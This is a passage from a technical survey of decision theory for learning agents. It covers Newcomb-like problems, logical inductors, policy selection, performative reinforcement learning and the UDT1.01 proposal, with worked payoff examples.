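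In another game, converging would be worse for the agent than not converging. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities, and it scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix, which earns −3 a round on average, whereas an agent that always plays rock draws every round. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy learners showed no sign of converging, and the ε-greedy learners kept switching their favourite move in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither kind converges in this game. With ε at 1%, the cycling learner's expected loss under its own policy is only about 0.09 a round, compared with 3 if it converged.

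### Promises and tests

The learners above must revisit the same few states to estimate anything. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems that may never repeat and may include mathematical questions too hard for it to settle. The agent still learns only from its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

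The agent considers a list of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also makes an estimate of its own reward in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
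- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests discredit it, in the sense that the sum of rewards minus promises falls without limit.

Neither requirement would constrain an agent much on its own, because the agent could avoid ever overestimating by estimating 0 in every round, or avoid having to test anything by estimating 1 in every round.

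One can build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis. The allowances shrink towards zero, so they hardly affect the average estimate. But each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even a discredited one can eventually afford another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, because a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice in advance could always promise a reward of 1 for some other option and never be tested.

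This removes the previous section's problem of the rich trader, which kept its money by betting on something that never happened. Here, a hypothesis can influence the agent only by winning the auction, and the agent then follows its recommendation and observes the reward. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 is always right, so the agent can't keep estimating $5.

The same argument gives the paper's first guarantee. If the agent can easily identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever it takes it, then its average reward is at least L in the long run. Suppose the agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and $1,001,000 counts as a reward of 1. Taking one box always gives 0.999, so a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts a reward of 0.999 is always correct. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.999 in all but finitely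 many rounds, and its average reward must also be at least 0.999 in the long run. Taking both boxes gives only 0.001, so the agent takes one box in nearly every round.

A similar guarantee covers unpredictable payoffs, including mathematical ones. If no efficient program can predict certain distant binary digits of pi, the agent learns to assign a value of one half to a bet that pays the digit. It therefore takes the bet over any alternative worth less than one half and declines it for any worth more.

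Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately avoid the usual standard for learners of this kind, which is low regret. Regret is how much more another action would have paid with the prediction held fixed, so it differs from the gap between an agent's reward and the best policy's. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 1/2 more. Randomising can reduce this regret, but minimising regret may be the wrong aim. In a version of Newcomb's problem in the paper's appendix, always taking the better-predicted option earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while never taking it earns 1/4 with no regret, so an agent that minimises regret would choose the policy with the lowest reward.

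The guarantee in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor foreseeing the tests as well as the ordinary choices. Suppose the predictor knows only how often the agent has taken one box so far, and the payoffs are those of Bell and colleagues, leaving aside the scale. If the agent nearly always took one box, it would earn about 10. It would then have to test a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes for a promised reward of 14. Each test would earn nearly 15, because the predictor wouldn't foresee it. The agent couldn't keep rejecting a hypothesis whose tests earned more than the promised reward, so taking one box isn't stable.

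Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues construct agents that cooperate in nearly all rounds and test rival hypotheses only in occasional rounds when the other player defects. A hypothesis might recommend defecting and predict a reward of 3, the previous section's payoff for defecting against a cooperator. But the agent gets 1 whenever it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis loses credibility.

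That construction relies on the two agents coordinating when to test, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. The agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 1, the amount each could secure by defecting, but neither can count on more than 1. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Bayesian agents can reach mutual cooperation in a different way, because each comes to treat its own cooperation as strong evidence that a similar opponent will also cooperate.

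This theory is not enough for an agent to find the best policy. The agent judges an option only by its reward in that round, so it has no reason to accept a small loss now so that others will treat it better later. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, and the agent can behave badly for any finite time before that.

### Learning how the environment responds

Since 2022, a separate line of research has studied the same difficulty under the name performative reinforcement learning. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is essentially ratifiability. They call it performatively optimal if it gets the highest reward once the environment has responded. In their example, an agent takes action a with probability θ and otherwise takes b. The reward is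 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always taking b is stable and gives an expected reward of 1/2. Taking a with probability 1/4 gives 1/2 + ε/8, because it raises the reward for b.

Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which a learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment change, and starts again. They prove that the process converges to a stable policy if the environment doesn't respond too strongly to the deployed policy and the objective includes a large enough penalty term. In Newcomb's problem, the same procedure would lead directly to taking both boxes.

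*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the limit on how strongly the environment responds to the policy. The learner produces a mixture of policies and draws one at random for each episode. With no assumptions about the environment, the mixture converges to local stability, which roughly means that no small change to the policies would help if the environments stayed as they were. Stability against every alternative policy can be impossible, even for mixtures. In the counterexample, one of two actions is safe at each step of a chain, and which one is safe depends on the policy in a way that makes the policy fail more often.

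Mixing doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, though. If the policies in a mixture take one box with probability p on average, always taking both boxes would earn 5p more against the same predictions, so only mixtures with p = 0 are stable. To find the best policy, a learner has to account for how its choice of policy changes the predictions.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps in whichever direction increases its reward, including the part of the increase that comes from the environment's response. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, slightly raising p, the probability of taking only the opaque box, loses 5 per unit because the agent gives up the transparent box more often, but gains 10 per unit because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. An ordinary learner accounts for only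 the loss, while this algorithm accounts for both effects and moves towards one-boxing because the net gain is 5. In a small grid world, the algorithm reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while a leading method that aims for stability stayed near 0.

Calculating the second term requires knowing how rewards and transitions vary with the policy, so the algorithm gives up much of the advantage of learning without a model of the predictor. The guarantee is also weak. Even for a convenient class of environments, Basu and colleagues prove only that the policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about the total reward from earning the maximum at every step.

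Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that deploys slightly different policies and uses the difference in their total rewards to estimate how to improve its policy. They prove that it gets close to the best policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly to policy changes, the learner visits every state often enough, and the objective includes a bonus for randomness that is large compared with the environment's response.

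The bonus changes which policy is best. In the Newcomb example, a bonus large enough to satisfy the theorem's condition would make it optimal to take one box only slightly more than half the time. Without the bonus, the learner would still move towards always taking one box here, because the policy's reward, 5 + 5p, rises up to p = 1, but the theorem would no longer cover it. The learner also has to give the predictor time to notice each new policy before measuring the reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also scores whole policies on Newcomb's problem, but its agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

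## Choosing the policy with early beliefs and acting with later ones

An agent that learns from reward alone stops paying in counterfactual mugging. To keep paying, it has to choose its policy from beliefs it held before it knew how the coin landed. A logical inductor has no prior to go back to, but it has a record of its earlier prices. In policy selection, the agent picks a policy using the inductor's prices from an early day, when the digit of pi is still uncertain, and then applies that policy to the prices from a much later day. Abram Demski proposed this design in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), about five weeks after *Predictable Exploration* sketched the same two-stage market.

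An inductor that never became sure of the digit would be more elegant. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one candidate, an inductor that is unsure which mathematical theory it is dealing with. If it is powerful, it will still expect the true digit and give little weight to a world in which the digit is odd, even if it hasn't been told that the subject is arithmetic, because inductors favour short descriptions. A short program generates the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description.

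### The algorithm

The agent faces a sequence of problems, and on problem n it has time to run the inductor for n steps. The design also needs a function f(n) that is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. It lists some candidate policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's prices after n steps as its input and outputs an action.
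3. For each candidate, it uses the early prices to calculate the expected reward given that it follows that policy.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. Now and then, at moments that traders in the early market can't predict, it instead chooses a policy from the list at random.
5. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives the late prices to the chosen policy, and takes the action that comes out.

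The late prices are the agent's observation. One candidate policy might take the $10 whatever the late prices are. Another might take the action with the highest expected reward according to the late prices, as an ordinary inductor agent does. So policy selection can still produce ordinary behaviour if the early prices favour the second policy.

Since a candidate can be any program, it could ignore the late prices and compute its own beliefs. Step 4 would then amount to building a successor and handing it control. Demski replies that the policies of interest are mostly fast ones that leave the computation to the late market, for example by comparing the expected rewards of the actions. A limit on the policies' running time would make sense, but the results don't depend on one.

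In step 3, n can be so large that the early market isn't yet trading sentences about problem n. The agent therefore estimates its reward in an unspecified problem x for which f(x) equals f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, the agent uses the day 10 prices for every problem from 1,024 to 2,047. This should do little harm, because the policy can look up the late prices of sentences about the actual n. For simplicity, Demski also assumes an inductor that can withstand traders with exponential time, while the usual definition allows them only polynomial time.

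### Growing the list of policies

The list can't contain every policy from the start. If a policy depends on ten yes-or-no facts and chooses between two actions, there are 2^1,024 possible policies. The agent adds candidates as n grows so that the list eventually includes the best policy.

If the agent adds policies to its list too quickly, it will keep choosing bad ones. For example, if 1,000 policies are all worth 5 and early estimates are wrong by up to 2 in either direction, the highest estimate will be close to 7, and the agent will choose that policy because of the error. Each policy's estimate becomes accurate in time, but if the list grows too fast, most policies on it are always recent additions with poor estimates.

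Traders can correct this overestimate by betting against the chosen policy if it is regularly worth δ less than its estimate. A trader can't single out the policy the agent will choose, because its orders must vary continuously with prices and a tiny price change can put a different policy on top. But it can bet against every policy whose estimate is within ε of the highest, with ε smaller than δ. Bets on policies the agent doesn't follow are void, and the bet against the policy it follows earns about δ, which is 2 in the example. A trader can't keep profiting this way forever against an inductor, so the overestimate has to shrink.

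This works only if the list grows slowly enough for an efficient trader in the early market to go through all of it, with ε shrinking as n grows. Demski didn't work out how slowly the list must grow, but thought it quite likely that some rate would work.

### Taking the 10 and paying for the coin

In the 5-and-10 problem, exploring policies bankrupts the rich trader just as exploring actions does, so the agent converges on taking the 10.

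With a logical coin, the agent's choice depends on whether the early market has computed the digit of pi. If f(n) steps aren't enough to compute it, the early price of "the digit is odd" is about one half, so the agent chooses to pay. By step n the late price of "the digit is even" may be close to 1, but the agent still pays, because the policy it chose is to pay if the digit is even. If f(n) steps are enough to compute the digit, the agent refuses. With a slower-growing f, the agent would pay on more coins, but it would choose its policy with cruder beliefs.

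The design also handles the hidden bit in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Let the large reward, which the agent gets on a 1 if the predictor expects it to take the $5 on a 0, be $100. An early market that hasn't seen the bit will come to value the four policies as follows:

| Action on a 0 | Action on a 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10 | $57.50 |
| $5 | $5 | $55.00 |
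| $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that waits until it has seen the bit ends up with the third policy.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide then how to handle any it found. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also suggested that the agent commit to ignoring the result of the coin. Demski agreed about the coin but didn't think all information divides neatly into things to ignore and things to use. In general, the agent has to decide how to react to each thing it might learn, which means choosing a policy.

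### Agent Simulates Predictor

Extra computing power can hurt an agent. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, now called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail and relies on a general understanding of how it reasons. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it works out whether the opaque box is full, treats the answer as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor understands the agent well enough to foresee this and leaves the box empty. An agent that couldn't run the simulation might have got the million.

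In the version of Newcomb's problem for inductors, the agent can run the inductor for n steps, while the predictor runs it for only g(n) steps, which is fewer. The predictor fills the opaque box if its price for "the agent takes one box" is at least 95%. An ordinary inductor agent can look up that price, since its own inductor has already run past step g(n). Whatever the price was, taking both boxes gets $1,000 more. Exploring single actions at random doesn't help either.

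Policy selection solves the problem if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n). On day f(n) the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do. By day g(n) the predictor has had time to recompute the agent's choice of policy, including any exploration. So the predictor fills the box when the agent tries out a policy of taking one box, and leaves it empty when the agent tries out a policy of taking both. The early market learns that the first policy earns $1,000,000 and the second $1,000.

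A policy of taking both boxes when the opaque box is full and one box when it is empty would average only about $50,000, because the predictor can foresee it. The agent would be doing the opposite of what the price predicts, like Garrabrant's program that goes left or right, so the price would settle near 95% and the box would be full only about 5% of the time. The agent can gain a little from the cutoff by taking one box with a probability just above 95%. The box is then always full, and the agent averages about $50 more than it would by always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its price, the best policy is to take one box every time.

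This solution depends on using a market. When agents reason by proof, the predictor in this problem has less time than the agent but stronger axioms, so it can prove things about the agent that the agent can't. A discussion under *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that searches only for short proofs. It can reason that if it takes one box, the predictor will find a short proof of this and fill the box, so it takes one box and gets the million. But nobody in the discussion could see how to make an agent stop early in this problem and think for longer in problems where that helps. To decide to stop, the agent would need to prove that the predictor could still foresee its action, and that the predictor's stronger axioms don't lead to false conclusions in the time the predictor has. Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that there is a proof length at which the agent can prove both.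 An inductor can learn from experience to trust the results of a stronger proof system, so for an inductor there probably is a suitable time to stop.

In a variant, someone creates an agent to plant flowers but gives it an unrelated goal. The creator runs the agent only after examining its code and confirming that it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection plants the flowers if the early market's prices still leave open whether the agent exists, because it can then compare policies by whether the creator would run them. The solution fails if the inductor's list of proved statements includes facts about the agent itself or data from its senses. The early prices could then imply that the agent exists, and planting would appear to have no benefit.

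### Asymptotic decision theory

An earlier design, asymptotic decision theory (ADT), also takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor. *Where does ADT go wrong* explains that the agent uses an embedder, a function that takes a strategy and returns the result of putting that strategy in the agent's place. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the embedder presents "always take one box" to both the predictor and the boxes, so the result is a million. The agent then copies the strategy with the best expected result.

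The agent also has to learn which embedder is right. From a list of embedders, it rejects any that gives the wrong result when the agent itself is the input, and uses the most optimistic of the rest. This goes wrong in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome is both going straight. An agent playing against a copy of itself might have three embedders on its list. "Copy" gives both drivers the chosen strategy, while "Delusion" and "Spoofer" give it to only one. In "Delusion", the other driver always believes it is facing an asymptotic agent. In "Spoofer", the other driver knows which strategy it is facing.

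All three embedders pass the test, because they all describe the real game when the input is the agent itself. "Spoofer" predicts the highest payoff, since an opponent who knows that you never swerve will swerve. Each copy reasons this way, as if it moved first, and they crash. The test still helps somewhat, because if the copies crashed every time, "Spoofer" would keep predicting a swerve that never happened, and the agents would have to drop it.

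However, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) shows that "Delusion" still makes the copies crash on a certain share of rounds. For example, suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.9 if both swerve, and 0 for a crash. While the copies go straight on less than 10% of rounds, "Delusion" values going straight at more than 0.9 and looks better than "Copy". The agents therefore use "Delusion" more often, until they crash about 10% of the time.

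The post adds a second test, which requires an embedder's prediction for an action to match the expected reward given that the agent takes that action. The test gives little weight to mismatches on actions the agent is unlikely to take, because conditional prices are unreliable for those actions. The post proves that an agent using both tests does as well on average, in the long run, as one that always takes the best action according to the true embedder. The proof assumes that the list is finite, that the true embedder is on it and passes both tests, and that the inductor's expectations match the actual results on average.

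With that guarantee, the design may lose what it was good at. A commenter on the post points out that an agent that takes the best action according to the true embedder takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee exploration. The commenter also argues that the inductor's ordinary conditional expectations, used as an embedder, always pass the tests, and that no other embedder that passes gives a stronger guarantee. They knew of no example in which the repaired agent beat an ordinary inductor agent.

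Policy selection was meant to get Agent Simulates Predictor right without going so badly wrong in games. Demski describes the early market as taking over the job of the embedder, who looks at a decision problem from outside and can put one agent after another into it to see how each does. To the agent inside, its own code and the predictor's choice are facts, and it isn't clear what it would mean for them to be different. An early market doesn't know those facts yet, so it can compare policies much as an outsider would. Demski doesn't think there is a single correct way to define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Each amount of computation gives its own version, and some have most of the properties we would want.

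### Several agents that choose early

Choosing a policy early helps against an opponent who observes and responds. In chicken, if the other driver knows that your policy is never to swerve, they have to swerve. In his follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argues that choosing early hurts when both players do it. Each wants to commit to a policy before the other does, without looking at what the other will do, so they in effect choose simultaneously though they need to coordinate. Players usually learn what to expect of each other through repeated play, real or imagined, and an agent that relies on early beliefs has had little chance to do so. Even with learning, they could settle into any of many stable patterns, including very bad ones.

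Demski's 2017 post contains a more hopeful guess about the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents might choose to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the late price of "the other player cooperates", and so raise each other's probability until both cooperate fully. This isn't an equilibrium, because each player would do better to cooperate slightly less than the other, but the agents might keep returning to something close to it. *Predictable Exploration* raises the possibility of a shrewder opponent, who teaches the agent to be generous by defecting against this policy and cooperating only with a more generous one. It isn't known what happens when the two agents use different functions f.

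### What the guarantees cover

Demski's claims are about what the agent converges to as n grows, and they give no bound for any particular n. Convergence is slow because the agent chooses its policy with the beliefs of day f(n). If f is the base-2 logarithm and the inductor needs until day 50 to learn which of two policies is better, the agent benefits only from problem 2^50 onwards, which is about the quadrillionth. The chosen policy can still use everything the inductor has learned by day n. The post's argument is informal and leaves some steps unfinished, such as the rate at which the list may grow. The agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, a problem about a letter demanding money, but it probably fails in Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it in order to explore.

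The design also depends heavily on f, and Demski has no principled way to choose it. In a 2019 post, he adds that the early prices would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent doesn't commit to a bad policy too soon.

Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, an existing version of updateless decision theory. In UDT 2, policies are programs, and the agent decides how long to think before choosing one. Demski replied that policy selection can be defined precisely, and that it is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by f. He didn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong. The difference in timing is also smaller than it looks, because an agent using policy selection can choose a policy of thinking longer before deciding.

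He himself called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", but he thought it worth writing up because it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew of.

### Locking in the policy

Updateless agents are attractive partly because they shouldn't want to replace themselves. It is hard to say whether an agent using policy selection would ever want to change itself, because the current design covers only single decisions. The agent for problem n cares only about its reward in problem n.

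Demski considers an extension in which the agent picks one policy for a series of decisions. At each decision, the policy receives the agent's observations so far and the prices of an inductor that has run for longer than before. He thinks one could probably prove some form of consistency over time, leaving aside changes that only make the code faster and cases where Omega pays agents to modify themselves. Instead of replacing itself with another policy that runs about as fast, the chosen policy could look up what the inductor expects that policy to do, and do it. A proof would probably need a limit on the policies' running time, which the original algorithm doesn't have.

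Demski doubts that such a result would be very satisfying. The agent chooses the policy once, with its early beliefs, and then can't change it. A clever policy might consider what better policies would do and copy them, but nothing ensures that the agent chooses a clever one. Even if the policy did copy better ones, one would want to check that it had good reasons. He would prefer an agent that could go on thinking about which policy to follow and still not want to replace itself, and he thinks policy selection is unlikely to lead to one.

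## Learning when to defer to one's past self

An agent using policy selection relies on the beliefs it held at a single early moment. In *UDT1.01*, Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), says that we have to "learn how to act like we aren't learning", and describes an agent that doesn't defer to one fixed moment. For each way an action might matter, the agent works out which of its earlier selves to consult. On everyday questions, it consults only its present self.

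UDT1.01 is named after two older versions of updateless decision theory, UDT1.0 and UDT1.1. UDT1.0 starts from the observation it has received and picks the single action with the best expected result under the prior, while UDT1.1 picks a whole policy. UDT1.1 wins a game in which two copies of an agent must name different letters, but UDT1.0 can fail. UDT1.01 stays close to UDT1.0 because comparing whole policies takes far too much computation.

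### Observations that no plan covers

Diffractor defines an observation as any data that can affect what the agent does. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide ahead of time how to react to it, as if filling in a row of a lookup table. It is unplanned if the agent couldn't or didn't do this. Camera input is usually plannable, while the result of a long calculation usually isn't.

An updateless agent's policy specifies responses only to plannable observations. But to choose that policy, the agent must compute numbers such as the chance of rain, or how much its conduct in a war affects the chance that a war breaks out. If these numbers had come out differently, it would have chosen a different policy, so it is reacting to them without having planned how.

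The agent could try to plan for these numbers too, with rows such as "if I calculate that this action is worth 0.03, do that". The table then becomes much larger, and the agent has to know what would happen if it reacted to each possible number in each possible way to fill in the new rows sensibly. Finding that out takes more calculation, which produces more unplanned observations. Moving everything into the prior doesn't help either, because a prior good enough to recognise complicated patterns, including those in the agent's own behaviour, takes a lot of computation, and the agent observes the results of that computation too.

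Policy selection sets the cutoff at f(n), so the agent reacts to the early prices without a plan and has a plan for the late ones. Wherever an agent sets the cutoff, there will be something before it that the agent has no plan for.

### Why it helps to look first

An agent could respond by ignoring unplanned information and committing itself to whatever seems best at the outset. The argument against this is a short inequality. Let x be what nature does, y the agent's action and f(x, y) the payoff, and let E be the average over x. Then

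max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)].

The left side is the most the agent can expect to get if it picks an action before seeing x, and the right side is the most it can expect if it sees x first. Suppose $10 lies behind one of two doors, chosen at random. An agent that picks a door without looking gets $5 on average, and one that learns where the money is before picking gets $10. The right side is never smaller, because after seeing x the agent can still take the action that was best on the left.

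An agent that fixes a lookup table in advance can do as well as one that looks first and then chooses. For example, the rule "open whichever door turns out to have the money" also earns $10. In general, the best table g, which assigns an action g(x) to each x, earns exactly E[max over y of f(x, y)], provided that the probabilities of x don't depend on which table the agent chose. If they do, a table can do better than looking first and then choosing. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the table "take one box whatever I see" makes it likely that the agent will see a million dollars.

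So an ideal table never does worse. But it is hard to find, because the agent has to know the payoffs and how the probabilities respond to its choice of table, and it may have to experiment to learn either. Diffractor therefore settles for a weaker standard. In any plannable situation, the agent shouldn't do worse than if it had committed to an action using only plannable information, because otherwise it would have reason to want to think less.

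The inequality also applies to the choice between deciding now and waiting. A later self will take whichever action looks best to it, and will value that action at least as highly as any action the present self would choose. If today's estimate for an action equals today's expectation of tomorrow's estimate, as it does for a logical inductor in the long run, waiting looks at least as good as deciding now. Diffractor argues that inductors converge on this view given some assumptions, and singles out as dubious the assumption that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action if the agent leaves the decision open.

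This assumption can fail in two ways. The agent may expect its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable direction, or it may face a simple opponent who can see a commitment the agent makes today but can't work out what the agent would decide tomorrow. In the second case, committing today gains the agent something that deciding well tomorrow wouldn't.

### How much one situation affects another

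UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about its environment. Suppose that at each of n steps the agent receives one of |O| possible observations and has |A| possible actions. To describe an environment that may respond to the whole policy, one has to give the probability of each next observation for every history and every policy. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, the description takes about 2^1,035 numbers. (That count has 312 digits.)

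Nobody can do much better without ruling out some environments. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes any departure from it. The class of all such environments is far too rich to be learnable, and Diffractor blames this for a decade of slow progress on updateless agents. Discussions of these agents assumed a prior over the environments, which hid most of the problem in the prior.

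Diffractor's restriction, local affineness, requires that when the agent becomes more likely to take an action in one situation, the probabilities of what it observes in another situation shift by an amount that doesn't depend on its behaviour anywhere else. One then only needs to know how behaviour in each situation affects observations in each other situation, which takes roughly |A| × |O|^(2n+1) numbers, or about 4.2 million in the ten-step example.

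The restriction is looser than it sounds, because an agent with a rough idea of its own policy can treat a smooth environment as locally affine for small changes around that policy, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. But far from that policy, the approximation may give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. An environment is strongly locally affine if it is locally affine and always gives valid probabilities.

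The influence of one situation on another is the size of its effect. If an action in situation B has an influence of 0.03 on situation A, switching that action changes the probability of what comes next in A by three percentage points.

We can use influence to assess whether an agent will stay bound forever by the foolish beliefs it started with. A rough test compares the probability that the agent's starting beliefs gave to its present situation with the influence that its action there has on its starting situation. If the probability is higher, the agent mostly acts to make its present situation go well; otherwise, it mostly acts for the sake of its starting situation.

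An agent may fail to learn if its influence on the start seems high everywhere. For example, it may give some weight to an environment that rewards one policy and punishes every departure from it. The agent then can't find out that it is wrong, because whatever it sees, it can suppose that its situation is hypothetical and that departing from the policy here would be punished elsewhere. It may therefore follow the policy forever, which is the updateless version of a trap.

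Strongly locally affine environments exclude this trap. With two actions and two observations, we can show this by starting with the policy that makes a given observation least likely and switching the action in one situation at a time until the observation is as likely as possible. Each switch adds that situation's influence to the probability. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so all the influences on one event add up to at most 1.

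By the rough test, the agent defers to its starting self only in situations where its influence on the start exceeds the probability of being in that situation. The expected number of times it defers is the sum of the probabilities of those situations, which is less than the sum of their influences, and so less than 1. This is only an average, and in a history that the starting beliefs considered very improbable, the agent might keep deferring often forever. The test also counts influence on only one event, whereas the full calculation adds up influences on many.

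### Four kinds of effect, and whose beliefs to use

An agent that has to learn how its environment works will have selves that disagree about what their actions do elsewhere, and these selves may work against each other. If they agreed on how the environment works, it wouldn't matter which one worked out the policy. UDT1.01 divides an action's consequences into four kinds and uses a different self's beliefs for each.

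| What the action may affect | Whose beliefs count |
|---|---|
| The future (causal effects) | The present self |
| What has already happened (retrocausal effects) | The past self that thought the present decision would affect it |
| What happens in other branches (acausal effects) | The latest self that didn't know which branch it would be in |
| Gains from committing early, which a later self overlooks | The past self that expected the oversight |

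In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are stranded in the desert, and Omega will drive you to town only if it predicts that you will pay it $10,000 once you arrive. When you are in town, paying causes you to lose $10,000. But in the desert, you believed that your rescue depended on what you would do in town. UDT1.01 uses that earlier belief, so you pay if your life is worth more to you than $10,000. Although this is called "retrocausal", nothing travels back in time.

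Such effects can also count against paying. In XOR blackmail, your house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000. Omega sends you a letter asking for $100 if you have termites or will pay, but not both. If you would pay, you get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average, including termite damage. If you would refuse, you get it 1% of the time and lose $100 on average. Being willing to pay makes the letter more likely without making termites less likely, so your past self, before receiving the letter, would want you to refuse.

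The last row of the table surprised Diffractor, who had first tried to write the rule down directly. Diffractor then asked which small change to an agent's way of thinking would improve it most, and got mostly the same rule with some additional terms. These terms correct for cases like the simple opponent, where an earlier self could see a special value in committing and expected its later self to ignore it.

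For effects on the past and on other branches, the agent uses the beliefs of the latest self that could still have committed it and hadn't yet seen the outcome. Diffractor reaches this choice by elimination:

- A self in another branch has no way to bind the agent, because it isn't in the agent's past. It may also be impossible to say what it would believe, for instance what you would think if the digits of pi were different.
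- A future self has beliefs that the agent can't yet consult.
- A more recent past self already knows the outcome, so it would say that the matter is settled and there is no reason to care about it.
- A more distant past self would prefer to learn more and commit later, so it would pass the decision on.

The argument for waiting in the last case depends on the same dubious assumption. When committing early has an effect of its own, an earlier self might not want to pass the decision on, and the correction is meant to compensate for this.

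This need not make an agent behave strangely. The last three kinds of effect are weighted by influence. If the agent believes that such situations are rare, its total influence on them is limited, and most of its decisions depend on ordinary causal effects.

### A counterfactual mugging, term by term

Diffractor describes these terms in words, so a worked example needs a choice of units. This one uses the value that each effect had for you before the coin toss, with Nesov's payoffs. The coin has come up tails, and Omega asks you for $100.

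1. **Causal effects.** By your own present beliefs, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, tails had a probability of one half, so this counts as −$50.
2. **Retrocausal effects.** Paying doesn't change how the coin landed or whether Omega asks, so this term is zero.
3. **Acausal effects.** The self to consult is the latest one that didn't know how the coin would land. It gave heads a probability of one half, and believed that you would get $10,000 there if you were going to pay on tails. This counts as +$5,000.
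4. **Early commitment.** Omega predicts your choice just as well whether or not you made a promise beforehand, so your earlier self saw no special value in promising, and this term is zero.

The total is $4,950 in favour of paying, the same as for the policy of paying in advance. An agent that used its present beliefs for all four terms would get a total of −$50, because by then it is certain the coin didn't land heads.

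The earlier self's view is one term in a sum, so other terms can outweigh it. Suppose that after the toss, you need the $100 for something you hadn't foreseen, and giving it up would now harm you as much as losing $12,000. The causal term becomes −$6,000, which outweighs the $5,000, so you refuse. The break-even point is a loss of $10,000. Diffractor compares this to a promise made with a life at stake, which shouldn't necessarily hold once the whole world is at stake. If you could find a way to keep the promise anyway without much harm, you would take it.

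With a logical coin, the agent consults the latest self that hadn't yet computed the digit of pi. This improves on policy selection, where the agent uses beliefs from step f(n) even if it didn't compute the digit until much later. An agent that spent years learning about predictors before it computed the digit can use everything it learned in those years. But if it computed the digit before it heard of Omega, the self it consults had never heard of Omega. That self could offer at most a general estimate that being the kind of agent that pays tends to work out well.

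An earlier self may never have more than such general estimates. It doesn't have the computing power to trace how each possible later decision would affect every other situation, but it can judge from experience that, for example, it usually benefits from keeping secrets even when revealing them seems harmless. Diffractor uses this to shrink the problem again. Each past self only has to track how much later actions change its own expected utility, not how they produce the change. The idea comes from the infra-Bayesian update rule, which sums up everything outside the agent's present situation in a few such quantities.

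This takes about |A| × |O|^n numbers, though the estimate may be missing a constant factor. In the ten-step example, that is about 2,048 numbers, down from 4.2 million. The count still grows exponentially with the number of steps. It would grow polynomially if the agent could sort future situations into a manageable number of similar groups, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to do this.

### What the improvement result says

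UDT1.01 uses a crude rule to turn its estimates into an action. It starts from a guess about its own policy and estimates, for each action, how its expected utility would change if it became slightly more likely to take that action here. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

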